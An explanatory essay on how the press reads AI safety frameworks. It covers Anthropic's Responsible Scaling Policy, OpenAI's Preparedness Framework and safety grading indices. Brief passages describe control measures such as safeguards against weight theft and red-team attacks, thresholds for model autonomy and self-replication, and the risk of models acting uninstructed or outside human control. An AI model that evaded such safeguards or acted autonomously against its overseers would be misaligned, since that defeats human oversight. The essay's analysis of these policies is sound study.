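# How newsletters, technology desks and general news outlets read AI safety frameworks

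## What does a safety framework say, and what does it take to read one closely?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models says which capabilities it would consider dangerous and which protections it promises to have in place once a model has them. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Specialist newsletters, technology desks and general news outlets have covered these documents since 2023, and people who don't read the documents themselves depend on that coverage to know what the companies promised and whether they later promised less.

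Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) that leading developers without a framework would now publish one. According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories agreed to set out the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and the steps to stay below them, and to commit not to develop or deploy a model if those steps fall short. Four more companies signed later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Its undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no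 such policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

### The parts of a framework

A threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The company tests its models to see how close they are to that ability. When a model reaches the threshold, the framework calls for safeguards against misuse by customers, theft of the model, or the model acting outside human control. Someone has to decide whether the tests and safeguards are good enough. Another clause governs how the company may change the framework.

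Not every framework has all these parts. METR found measures against misuse, some form of oversight and a provision for updates in all twelve. Nine had capability thresholds (all but Naver, Cohere and Nvidia), and eight set conditions for halting a model's development (all but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI). So readers who learn only that a company "has published a safety framework" can't know whether the document obliges the company to stop anything.

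Thresholds on the same subject also differ in what they measure, so two companies can both report that a model is below "the bioweapons threshold" and mean different things. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers meaningful help to novices beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them. Anthropic's nearest equivalent in 2025 used the online resources available in 2023 as its baseline. Google DeepMind asks whether a model adds to the expected severe-scale harm from actors with low to medium resources.

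### One threshold, worked through

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force from May 14, 2025 until a comprehensive rewrite replaced it in February 2026. It has nineteen numbered pages and 22 footnotes, which contain several of its most important terms.

The policy has four thresholds, two for weapons and two for automated AI research. Cyberattacks are subject only to "ongoing assessment", with no threshold or fixed safeguards, which is easy to miss in a list of the risks the policy covers. The lower weapons threshold is CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The safeguards come in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, as it explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*. At the time of version 2.2, the default was ASL-2, and reaching CBRN-3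 triggered ASL-3.

A model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to acquire and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test, set out in an appendix, compares what these people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. It concedes in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

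Even the short definition is worth checking, because the policy words it in two ways. In the summary table, the model must help people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons, which means assisting with the whole process. In the appendix, help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them is enough, so helping with one step might qualify. Anthropic points readers to the appendix for the full definition, so the broader wording presumably governs. Under footnote 16, though, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, resolves unintentional ambiguities.

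Testing starts with a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic assessed in full. A model qualifies if its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, has risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements made after training have accumulated. If the model qualifies, staff map the ways someone could misuse it, test a version without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and estimate how much the results would improve with further work.

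If Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it, even without finding that the model is dangerous. Anthropic can also apply the higher standard before it is sure of the need, as it did with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents this step as erring on the side of caution. An article reporting that Opus 4 had crossed the bioweapons threshold would therefore have been wrong, even though the safeguards were in force.

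Those safeguards form two standards. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard deals with misuse. Anthropic must work out how an attacker might exploit the model and build layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another lets through. Testers then attack the system, and the company must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. It must also repair breaches promptly, decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is working, and set rules for any trusted users who receive a less restricted version. If a partner hosts the model, Anthropic must document how the same criteria are met there.

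The ASL-3 Security Standard aims to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone who has them to run the model. It requires access controls, checks on the software and hardware supply chain, monitoring and independent testing. Anthropic expects to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees on security and related work. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

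A journalist who stopped here would have an accurate summary. A close reader would also ask who applies these rules and when they can be set aside.

Anthropic applies its safety framework to itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on whether a model is below the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Before going ahead, they share each decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but neither can veto it at that point under the policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

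The threshold also depends largely on the word "significantly". In footnote 20, Anthropic admits that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of particular capabilities that would prompt stronger measures, which it treats as sensitive and plans to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, identified the same gap. An outsider cannot tell from the document whether a given model has crossed the threshold, though there is a decent argument for secrecy, since a precise list of worrying weapons capabilities could help the wrong people. The attack tests have no published pass mark either, and footnote 10 does not specify the hours, the level of access or the criteria for failure.

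If the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready when a model needs them, the same two officers may approve faster or simpler interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If that fails, Anthropic must withdraw the model or, where security is the problem, delete its weights, though it expects such steps to be rarely necessary. Under footnote 17, Anthropic might also lower its own requirements if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. It reasons that its added contribution to the danger would then be small. It would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. An article that described version 2.2 as an unconditional promise not to release dangerous models without safeguards would therefore be inaccurate.

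The remaining check is to compare the framework with its previous version, and here the change is in footnote 11. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from March 31, 2025, the company promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In version 2.2, it promises controls against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without access to "systems that process model weights". Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, now counts as a sophisticated insider and falls outside the standard. The glossary does not define those systems. Anthropic calls the number of employees capable of theft "relatively small" but gives no figure.

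Both versions list "internal employees" in the main text among the groups the standard covers. Someone who compared the versions but skipped the footnotes would find that line unchanged.

### Version histories and redlines

A version history is a company's dated list of the editions of its framework, usually with a short account of each change. A redline is a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion. By August 2026, the version history on Anthropic's website listed nine editions, from 1.0 to 3.4, each with its effective date. Five of the eight revisions have a redline. The three without one, 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, include the two largest rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite might be nearly unreadable, but without one the reader has to compare two long documents by hand.

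The history also describes changes in the company's own words. In the entry for version 2.2, Anthropic calls it "a minor revision". The entry states plainly which insiders the standard no longer covers, but readers cannot tell from it how wide the new exclusion is, because the definition of a sophisticated insider is in the footnote.

Anthropic's web page summary of version 2.1 omits a commitment that the company dropped. The page reports a new general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The changelog at the back of the policy also explains that this replaced a commitment Anthropic had decided not to keep, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The newsletter Obsolete discussed the change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's spokesperson replied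 that the company has a defined process for amendments, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. That answers the charge that anyone can alter the policy at will, but doesn't address whether readers could easily see what had been removed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same gap between summary and changelog. The web page describes one revision as a change to the threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern". According to the changelog, this means Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, as long as the overall pace was steady or slowing.

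In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. By version 3.4, it promised to publish the text "prior to or on" the effective date, which permits same-day notice. The changelog has no separate entry for this change; it describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post. The change is small, but it affects how much warning outsiders get, and finding it means comparing two PDFs.

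Anthropic publishes all of this material, so it would be hard to accuse the company of concealment, but reading it closely takes work. A reader has to know that a new version exists, distrust the summary enough to open the document, read the footnotes, and know the subject well enough to see that changing "most" to "basic" alters who counts as a threat. A redline helps, but it marks a corrected comma and a narrowed promise in the same way.

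### Three kinds of outlet and a scale of depth

A specialist newsletter is a publication about AI or AI policy, sent mainly by email to subscribers. A technology desk is the group of reporters who cover the technology industry, either at a general or business publication such as TIME or at a technology title. A general news outlet is a newspaper, broadcaster or news agency that writes for the general public, represented here by stories from outside its technology desk.

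This reference uses its own five-step depth scale to compare how far articles go into a framework's text. Each article gets the highest score it reaches. The right-hand column shows what coverage of the insider change in version 2.2 would involve at each score.

| Score | What the article does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only mentions the framework | Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy |
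| 1 | Names the main change | Anthropic narrowed its promise on insider theft |
| 2 | Names particular thresholds or safeguards | The change affects the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 3 | Quotes clauses or paraphrases them correctly | The standard excludes insiders with access to systems that process model weights |
| 4 | Compares the clauses with the earlier version and judges the effect | Version 2.1 excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders, and the new wording could exempt many more staff |

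The scale measures depth, not accuracy. Obsolete's article scores a 4 because it compares the 2023 promise with the 2025 text and judges the difference, but after publication its author had to add that a redline linked from Anthropic's version history did discuss the change. Coverage of a company's first framework cannot score above 3 because there is no earlier version to compare it with, so scores from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable.

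The scores also come from one reader's judgment of a hand-picked set of articles. A proper study would sample articles systematically and have a second person score them independently, to see how often the two agreed. A one-point gap between two articles means little, and averages for a whole class of outlet would suggest more precision than the method has.

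## Who reads these documents closely, and how does their reading reach other people?

Reading a framework this closely can take most of a day, and few reporters have that much time when a company publishes one. The people who do are mostly newsletter writers, whose subscribers tend to follow AI already, so a finding about a footnote usually reaches other people only after a reporter, an advocacy group or a rating organisation repeats it in shorter form.

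### Newsletters

Transformer, which covers the politics of advanced AI, is the newsletter most like a conventional newsroom. In an April 2026 job advertisement, it reported a staff of four and more than 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington. It hoped to pass 20,000 by the end of the year and was already paying for LinkedIn campaigns to find new subscribers. By default, subscribers get two or occasionally three emails a week, including a weekly briefing.

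Its reporters do read long documents. In April 2026, Celia Ford wrote about the 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model). Anthropic described Mythos as its best-aligned model, meaning the one that behaves most as intended, but also as the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. A reporter in a hurry could have covered only one of these claims. Ford explained that both could be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave.

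Zvi Mowshowitz publishes much more often. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, usually has five posts a week, including a long round-up of AI news. He doesn't expect anyone to read it all, and puts the items he considers most important in bold in the table of contents. Because he publishes himself, no editor makes him cut a comparison of two clauses for space, but readers have to be willing to scroll down to it. The newsletter's entry in Reletter, a third-party directory, lists "hundreds of paid subscribers" even though every issue is free. That figure is rough and leaves out the free readers.

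A single freelance journalist writes Obsolete while also working on a book about the race to build superintelligent machines. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, aims its free newsletter at people with no technical background. Each issue covers a few subjects. In June 2026, the newsletter covered a papal encyclical on AI, one of the center's own papers and a mathematical problem that an AI model had solved. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the July 21 issue, opened with new models from three companies. News of a revised framework competes with subjects like these for a few paragraphs.

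Jack Clark started Import AI in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic five years later. He presumably knows more than any outside writer about how Anthropic chose its thresholds, but his position makes it hard for him to tell readers if the company chose them poorly.

### Access, exclusives and embargoes

Reporters at TIME, Axios, TechCrunch and Fortune have the advantage of access to the companies, but they write for people who may never have heard of a safety framework. They often have well under a thousand words to explain what one is and what has changed, and they cover lawsuits, funding rounds and product launches in the same week.

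Much of that access comes with conditions. Under an embargo, a company gives a document early to reporters, who may work for several outlets and agree not to publish before a set time. Under an exclusive, only one outlet gets the document or interview. Either way, reporters can read the document before outlets without access see it, and can question the people who wrote it.

In return, the company chooses the day and usually gives the first explanation of what changed. The terms may prevent the reporter from showing the text to an outside expert, who might remember what the company promised in the last version. A reporter who hopes for the next exclusive also has a reason to stay on good terms with the press office. The article doesn't have to be uncritical, though, and an embargo can help with close reading because a reporter who gets the text two days early has more time to read it than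 one who gets it on release.

Readers rarely see these arrangements, but one seems to have gone wrong in May 2025. TIME published an article about Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic had announced the model, took it down, and restored it shortly after the announcement. Obsolete noticed that the restored article was marked 6:45 a.m. Pacific, although it had not reappeared until 9:45, and suspected a time zone mix-up. That is plausible, since 9:45 in New York is 6:45 in California.

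The same article is also good evidence for the value of access. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons. He added that, according to the company's modelling, someone might be able to use it to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Even a careful reader of the Responsible Scaling Policy could not have learned this, because the policy contains rules, not test results. Obsolete, which was about to criticise Anthropic for changing the rules, took Kaplan's remarks from TIME. TIME also had the exclusive on Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

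The newsletter Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* rules out quote approval and sending drafts to people quoted in an article. Reporters may check technical details with a source and must put criticism to a company before publishing it. So a company can correct a fact without seeing how the article presents it. The document doesn't mention embargoes.

### Wire services and national newspapers

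A wire service such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) sells the same article to many outlets, which can cut it or give it a new headline. Its reporters write for readers in dozens of countries, so they have little room to discuss the exact wording of a clause. One reporter's reading of a framework, including any mistakes, may then appear on several continents within a day.

Business and technology publications also reuse each other's work. In December 2025, Patrick Kulp wrote *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) for Tech Brew. Fortune ran his report the same day as *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), under a headline about Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earning some of the worst grades possible. A count of articles would therefore include one person's reading twice.

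National newspapers add their own reporting, but their articles are short and often draw on other outlets. The Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean daily, covered the July 2026 AI Safety Index in a short article on page 23 and credited its first quotation to Axios.

### Who pays for the reading

Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also has other funders. Transformer takes no advertising and says its funders neither choose nor review its stories. Its stated view is that transformative AI may be close and could pose risks to society as a whole. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, came from The Economist and other newsrooms. Transformer also lists his former job as head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that has long treated AI risk as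 a priority. Staff may not own shares in the companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not write about that company. Transformer does not disclose friendships, an exemption that may matter more than the ban on shares in a field as small as AI safety.

Other newsletters have ties to the companies themselves. Obsolete's author received money from the Omidyar Network, which has also invested in Anthropic, and disclosed this in the article that accused Anthropic of backing away from a promise. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, is engaged to a software engineer at Anthropic, and Platformer's *Ethics policy* commits him to sending every new subscriber a link to that disclosure. By contrast, Timothy B. Lee's *Disclosure Statement* (2026) states that his newsletter, Understanding AI, has no outside donors or investors and has supplied more than 90 percent of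 his income since the start of 2024, though he still depends on keeping his subscribers. The Center for AI Safety has the plainest conflict because its newsletter reports on its own research, and the June 2026 issue openly identifies the paper as the Center's.

At the larger outlets, the money more often comes from AI companies. OpenAI and TIME announced a multi-year content deal in June 2024. The next month, Fortune joined a revenue-sharing programme at Perplexity, an AI search company. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay for new local newsrooms at Axios, and Mistral signed a deal to use AFP's articles in its chatbot. TechCrunch sells conference sponsorship to the industry it covers. Some publishers have the opposite interest. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the Seoul Shinmun prints a notice under its articles forbidding their use to train AI.

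Grants also help fund these desks. Tarbell pays for fellows at other newsrooms, which have included TIME. So some of the philanthropic money behind Transformer has also supported reporting at a mainstream magazine, where fewer readers would expect it.

These ties did not obviously soften coverage in the few cases where an article can be checked against one. Obsolete criticised a company in which its author's funder had invested. AFP reported in the second paragraph of its story on the July 2026 Index that Mistral had come last, and Axios put OpenAI's grade near the top of its own story. Neither article mentioned the outlet's deal with the company, which readers had a right to know about if the deal was still running. But conflicts of interest may mostly affect which stories editors decide not to pursue, and published articles can't show that.

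### Turning a framework into a grade

A reporter who doesn't have a day to study a framework can quote someone who has read it closely. Several organisations now publish grades or percentages, which fit easily into a headline.

The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out on July 7. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, and each decided which indicators mattered most. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral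 failed.

Safety frameworks are only one of the six domains and account for four of the 37 indicators. The rest of the overall grade depends on factors such as watermarks, whistleblower policies, safety benchmarks and military contracts. Readers of an article that gives only the overall grade therefore learn almost nothing about what a framework promises.

The frameworks domain has its own grades, which should also be read with care. The table compares them with the grades in the previous summer's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

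| Company | Safety Frameworks grade, July 2025 | Safety Frameworks grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

The first four companies all improved their grades, yet the 2026 edition singles them out for having weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Both can be true because a company can add pages on how it identifies and governs risk while loosening the clause on stopping, and the grade covers all of it. The panel's membership also changes a little between editions, so a one-step difference may mean nothing. Still, anyone who followed only the grades would have concluded that the frameworks were getting stronger.

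Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The Institute says that these grades, and DeepSeek's F, largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The Institute is also an advocate. Its two-page summary says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on the companies, and its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* page lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that the Institute launched in early 2026. The 37 indicators include whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute about policy, though the experts decide how many. Separately, the Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

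SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, looks only at the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria. An earlier SaferAI score sheet, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Risk Identification* (2025), shows how the scores are calculated. Anthropic scored 50 percent for covering the risks that researchers have described and 10 percent for explaining why it had left some out. The two criteria count equally, so Anthropic got 30 percent for dealing with known risks. That score counted for 40 percent of the risk identification mark, which counted for a quarter of the total.

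Explaining the omissions was therefore worth 5 percent of the total score (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25), and a perfect explanation would have raised Anthropic's total by 4.5 percentage points. The median total in the later study was 18 percent, so a page or two of good drafting can noticeably raise a company's score even if its practices don't change. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a written commitment may not reflect what the company does.

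Anthropic scored highest in that study with 34 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51 percent. The scores were low partly because most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and only Anthropic documented a role resembling an executive risk officer.

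Stelling and colleagues cover 780 pairs of company and criterion, and for each they give a score, the relevant quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A reporter on deadline could use this to trace a percentage score to the relevant clause in the framework in a few minutes.

SaferAI isn't a neutral examiner either. It took its criteria from a model of good risk management that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had proposed with others. That model draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain, but its own panel does the grading. So when both rank Anthropic first, their opinions aren't fully independent.

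Academic scores add to the confusion about what a good mark is. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, compared company policies with 42 practices listed by the UK government and found that no company met more than 82 percent of them. The choice of criteria matters at least as much as the documents, as that 82 percent, SaferAI's 34 and the Index's B- show. Stelling and colleagues also describe two proposals for grading frameworks. Alaga and colleagues suggested seven criteria marked from A to F, and Titus suggested nine, but they did not apply their criteria themselves.

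Others summarise without scoring, as METR does in its comparison of common elements. A forum post called *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* compares the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks in one table. These summaries are better guides to the texts than any grade, but they don't identify a winner or a loser for a reporter to write about.

### What the news kept of the July 2026 Index

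Three articles show how much of the Index remained after the last step: a technology desk article, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026); an AFP wire story, in the version NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*; and a national newspaper article, Min Na-ri's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026) in the Seoul Shinmun, whose title says roughly that AI companies are absorbed in development while safety retreats.

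| What the article gave | Axios | AFP (in NDTV) | Seoul Shinmun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' overall grades, out of nine | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Names of all six domains | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weakened pledges to pause | Yes | No | Yes |
| A quotation from any framework | No | No | No |
| The Institute's record of advocacy | Yes | No | No |
| Score on the depth scale | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Axios led with the weakened pledges and put the grades underneath. It also explained the method, warned that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI, and printed a reply from Mistral, which argued that the Index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. According to the Index, the four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause *unilaterally*, and some had tied pausing to what competitors do. Axios mentioned neither point, so its readers couldn't tell whether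 a company had given up on pausing altogether or would now pause only if its rivals did.

Axios also reported a claim by Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He correctly noted that more than half of them had taken part, but xAI, which had answered before, did not answer this time. Tegmark also has an interest in the survey's success.

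AFP gave more space to military uses of AI and to the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model. It swapped the ranks of DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, although its second paragraph had correctly put DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh. It also wrongly reported that all nine companies were failing on existential threats, but Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in that domain and Google DeepMind got a D. NDTV notes that its staff changed only the headline, so both errors were presumably in the wire copy. AFP's reporting on the Index also ran in Brazil, as Estado de Minas' *Indústria global de IA não atende padrões de segurança, alerta relatório* (2026), and in Canada, as Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

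In this case, the general newspaper covered the frameworks more closely than the wire service. Min reported the weakened pledges and quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, who said companies were retreating from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards. But she wrote that the companies had weakened or scrapped their danger levels, whereas the Index says they weakened their promise to stop when approaching those levels.

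Other outlets chose different parts of the same document. Krishan's independent newsletter article, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), opened with Anthropic's reported link to the bombing of a school in Iran and put the weakened red lines in the subtitle. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* listed the domains and gave scores to two decimal places. A month after the release, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its readers, presumably including many business software buyers, that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

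The missing detail is on the third and fourth pages of the Index, in a table of recommendations for each company. The Index urges Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitments in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It asks OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks inside the company. It also says xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision whether to release a model. Each would fit in one sentence of a news story, but none appears in the Axios, AFP or Seoul Shinmun articles.

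## How were the first frameworks covered in 2023 and 2024?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a first safety framework between September 2023 and May 2024, and Anthropic rewrote its own in October 2024. Much of the detailed analysis appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, which he reposts there. Some participants worked at Anthropic or had helped develop the idea of such policies, so they knew the documents well but were not outsiders.

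### Did Anthropic promise to pause?

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. It placed its existing models at ASL-2 and set stricter safeguards for ASL-3, the level for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting on their own. The threshold for autonomy was a 50 percent success rate on tasks related to surviving and replicating without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so in time.

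METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed a week later and gave a general definition. In an RSP, a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing to deploy or scale up would be too dangerous. METR added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

The argument took a while to start. LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of posts on the subject, lists two from September and seven from October 14 to 29, shortly before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about the policy at the UK's AI Safety Summit. Mowshowitz's essay on these policies, a 37-minute read, came out on December 5, eleven weeks after Anthropic released its policy.

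Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigners for a pause in AI development lacked a coherent policy and that good scaling policies provided a concrete one. Critics objected that Anthropic had not made clear when it would stop, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. An Anthropic employee replied, with some irritation, by quoting bold text on the policy's second page that committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The employee also pointed to the ASL-3 requirements, which said that attackers without state backing must be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, and that world-class experts must have tried and failed to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe.

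The policy did contain conditions, contrary to the critics' claim. Their better argument was that the security requirements were a list of jobs Anthropic could finish whenever it chose to spend the money, so nothing it learned about a model's behaviour would by itself force it to stop training. The employee conceded that Anthropic had not yet set out conditions for halting training other than the ones on security. Requiring the security work first still mattered, in the employee's view, because Anthropic would have to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before that work was ready.

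Another critic objected to the wording "and/or", which, read alone, would let Anthropic delay a release while it kept training larger models. The employee replied that training and deployment had separate triggers elsewhere in the document. Neither side expected to persuade the other, and one participant opened a prediction market on whether the security rules would ever cause a pause.

By that point they agreed on most of what the text required and disagreed mainly about whether it was fair to call it "a commitment to pause". A news story could have summarized the substance in two sentences, saying that Anthropic would stop training if its security wasn't ready for a more dangerous model and that it hadn't yet said what else would make it stop. It is unclear whether any general outlet reported the dispute.

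Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind, but that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. He had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies and was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which a reporter quoting him would have needed to mention.

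*What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) is a written conversation between Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt. One of them objected to the name because it implies that a company can scale responsibly and ought to continue. He suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which companies would say when they would stop and when they would start again. The other liked that term but noted that it left out the safeguards. They also corrected METR's definition, since a policy can only record what a developer *claims* it can handle safely. One of them had to ask how ASL-3 and ASL-4 were defined, and the other gave rough definitions from memory. If people this engaged had trouble remembering the definitions, newspaper readers would have needed a good deal of help to understand them.

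Habryka and Greenblatt also saw a tension between using a document to predict what a company will do and using it to bind the company. The tension persisted. In version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic described the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A later reviewer, commenting on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called the original presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require pausing. One of the people who had developed the idea of such policies with METR defended the 2026 rewrite, which removed the pause commitment, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and asked readers to see these policies as "works in progress rather than sacred cows". I think the critics of 2023 had identified the right weakness, even where they misdescribed the text.

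### OpenAI's risk levels and the power of its board

OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023. The framework covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, each rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

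The board's power was the obvious lead for a newspaper, because the directors had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, a month earlier and he had returned within days. It is unclear whether news reports did lead with it and neglect the risk levels. Such a story would have been accurate, but its readers would not have learned that OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group and could decide without them, or what a model had to be able to do before the group, the leadership or the board had a decision to make.

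In the weapons category of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. A model rated Critical could help anyone at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, doubted that the gap between the two levels was large, because he thought a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of such a course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook.

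Mowshowitz's most important finding was that OpenAI applied its limit on further development to a model's score *after* safeguards, so it could keep training a model with Critical abilities if it judged that its safeguards brought the risk down to High. He objected that nobody knew whether training such a model was itself safe, and wanted OpenAI to stop before a model could reach that level. OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks uninstructed, but he doubted that anyone could supply it, especially for persuasion.

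He also worried about the board's role, because OpenAI's structure treated a decision to proceed and a decision to halt alike. He would have given the technical team, the advisers, the leadership and the board each a veto over risky steps. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise against flying but not prevent it. Even so, he said the document had exceeded his expectations.

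On the day OpenAI released its framework, Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared several companies' frameworks for LessWrong, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023) that it was a good day for AI safety. A day later he added that the High and Critical thresholds might be far too high, so that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category, which he thought would be a fatal flaw.

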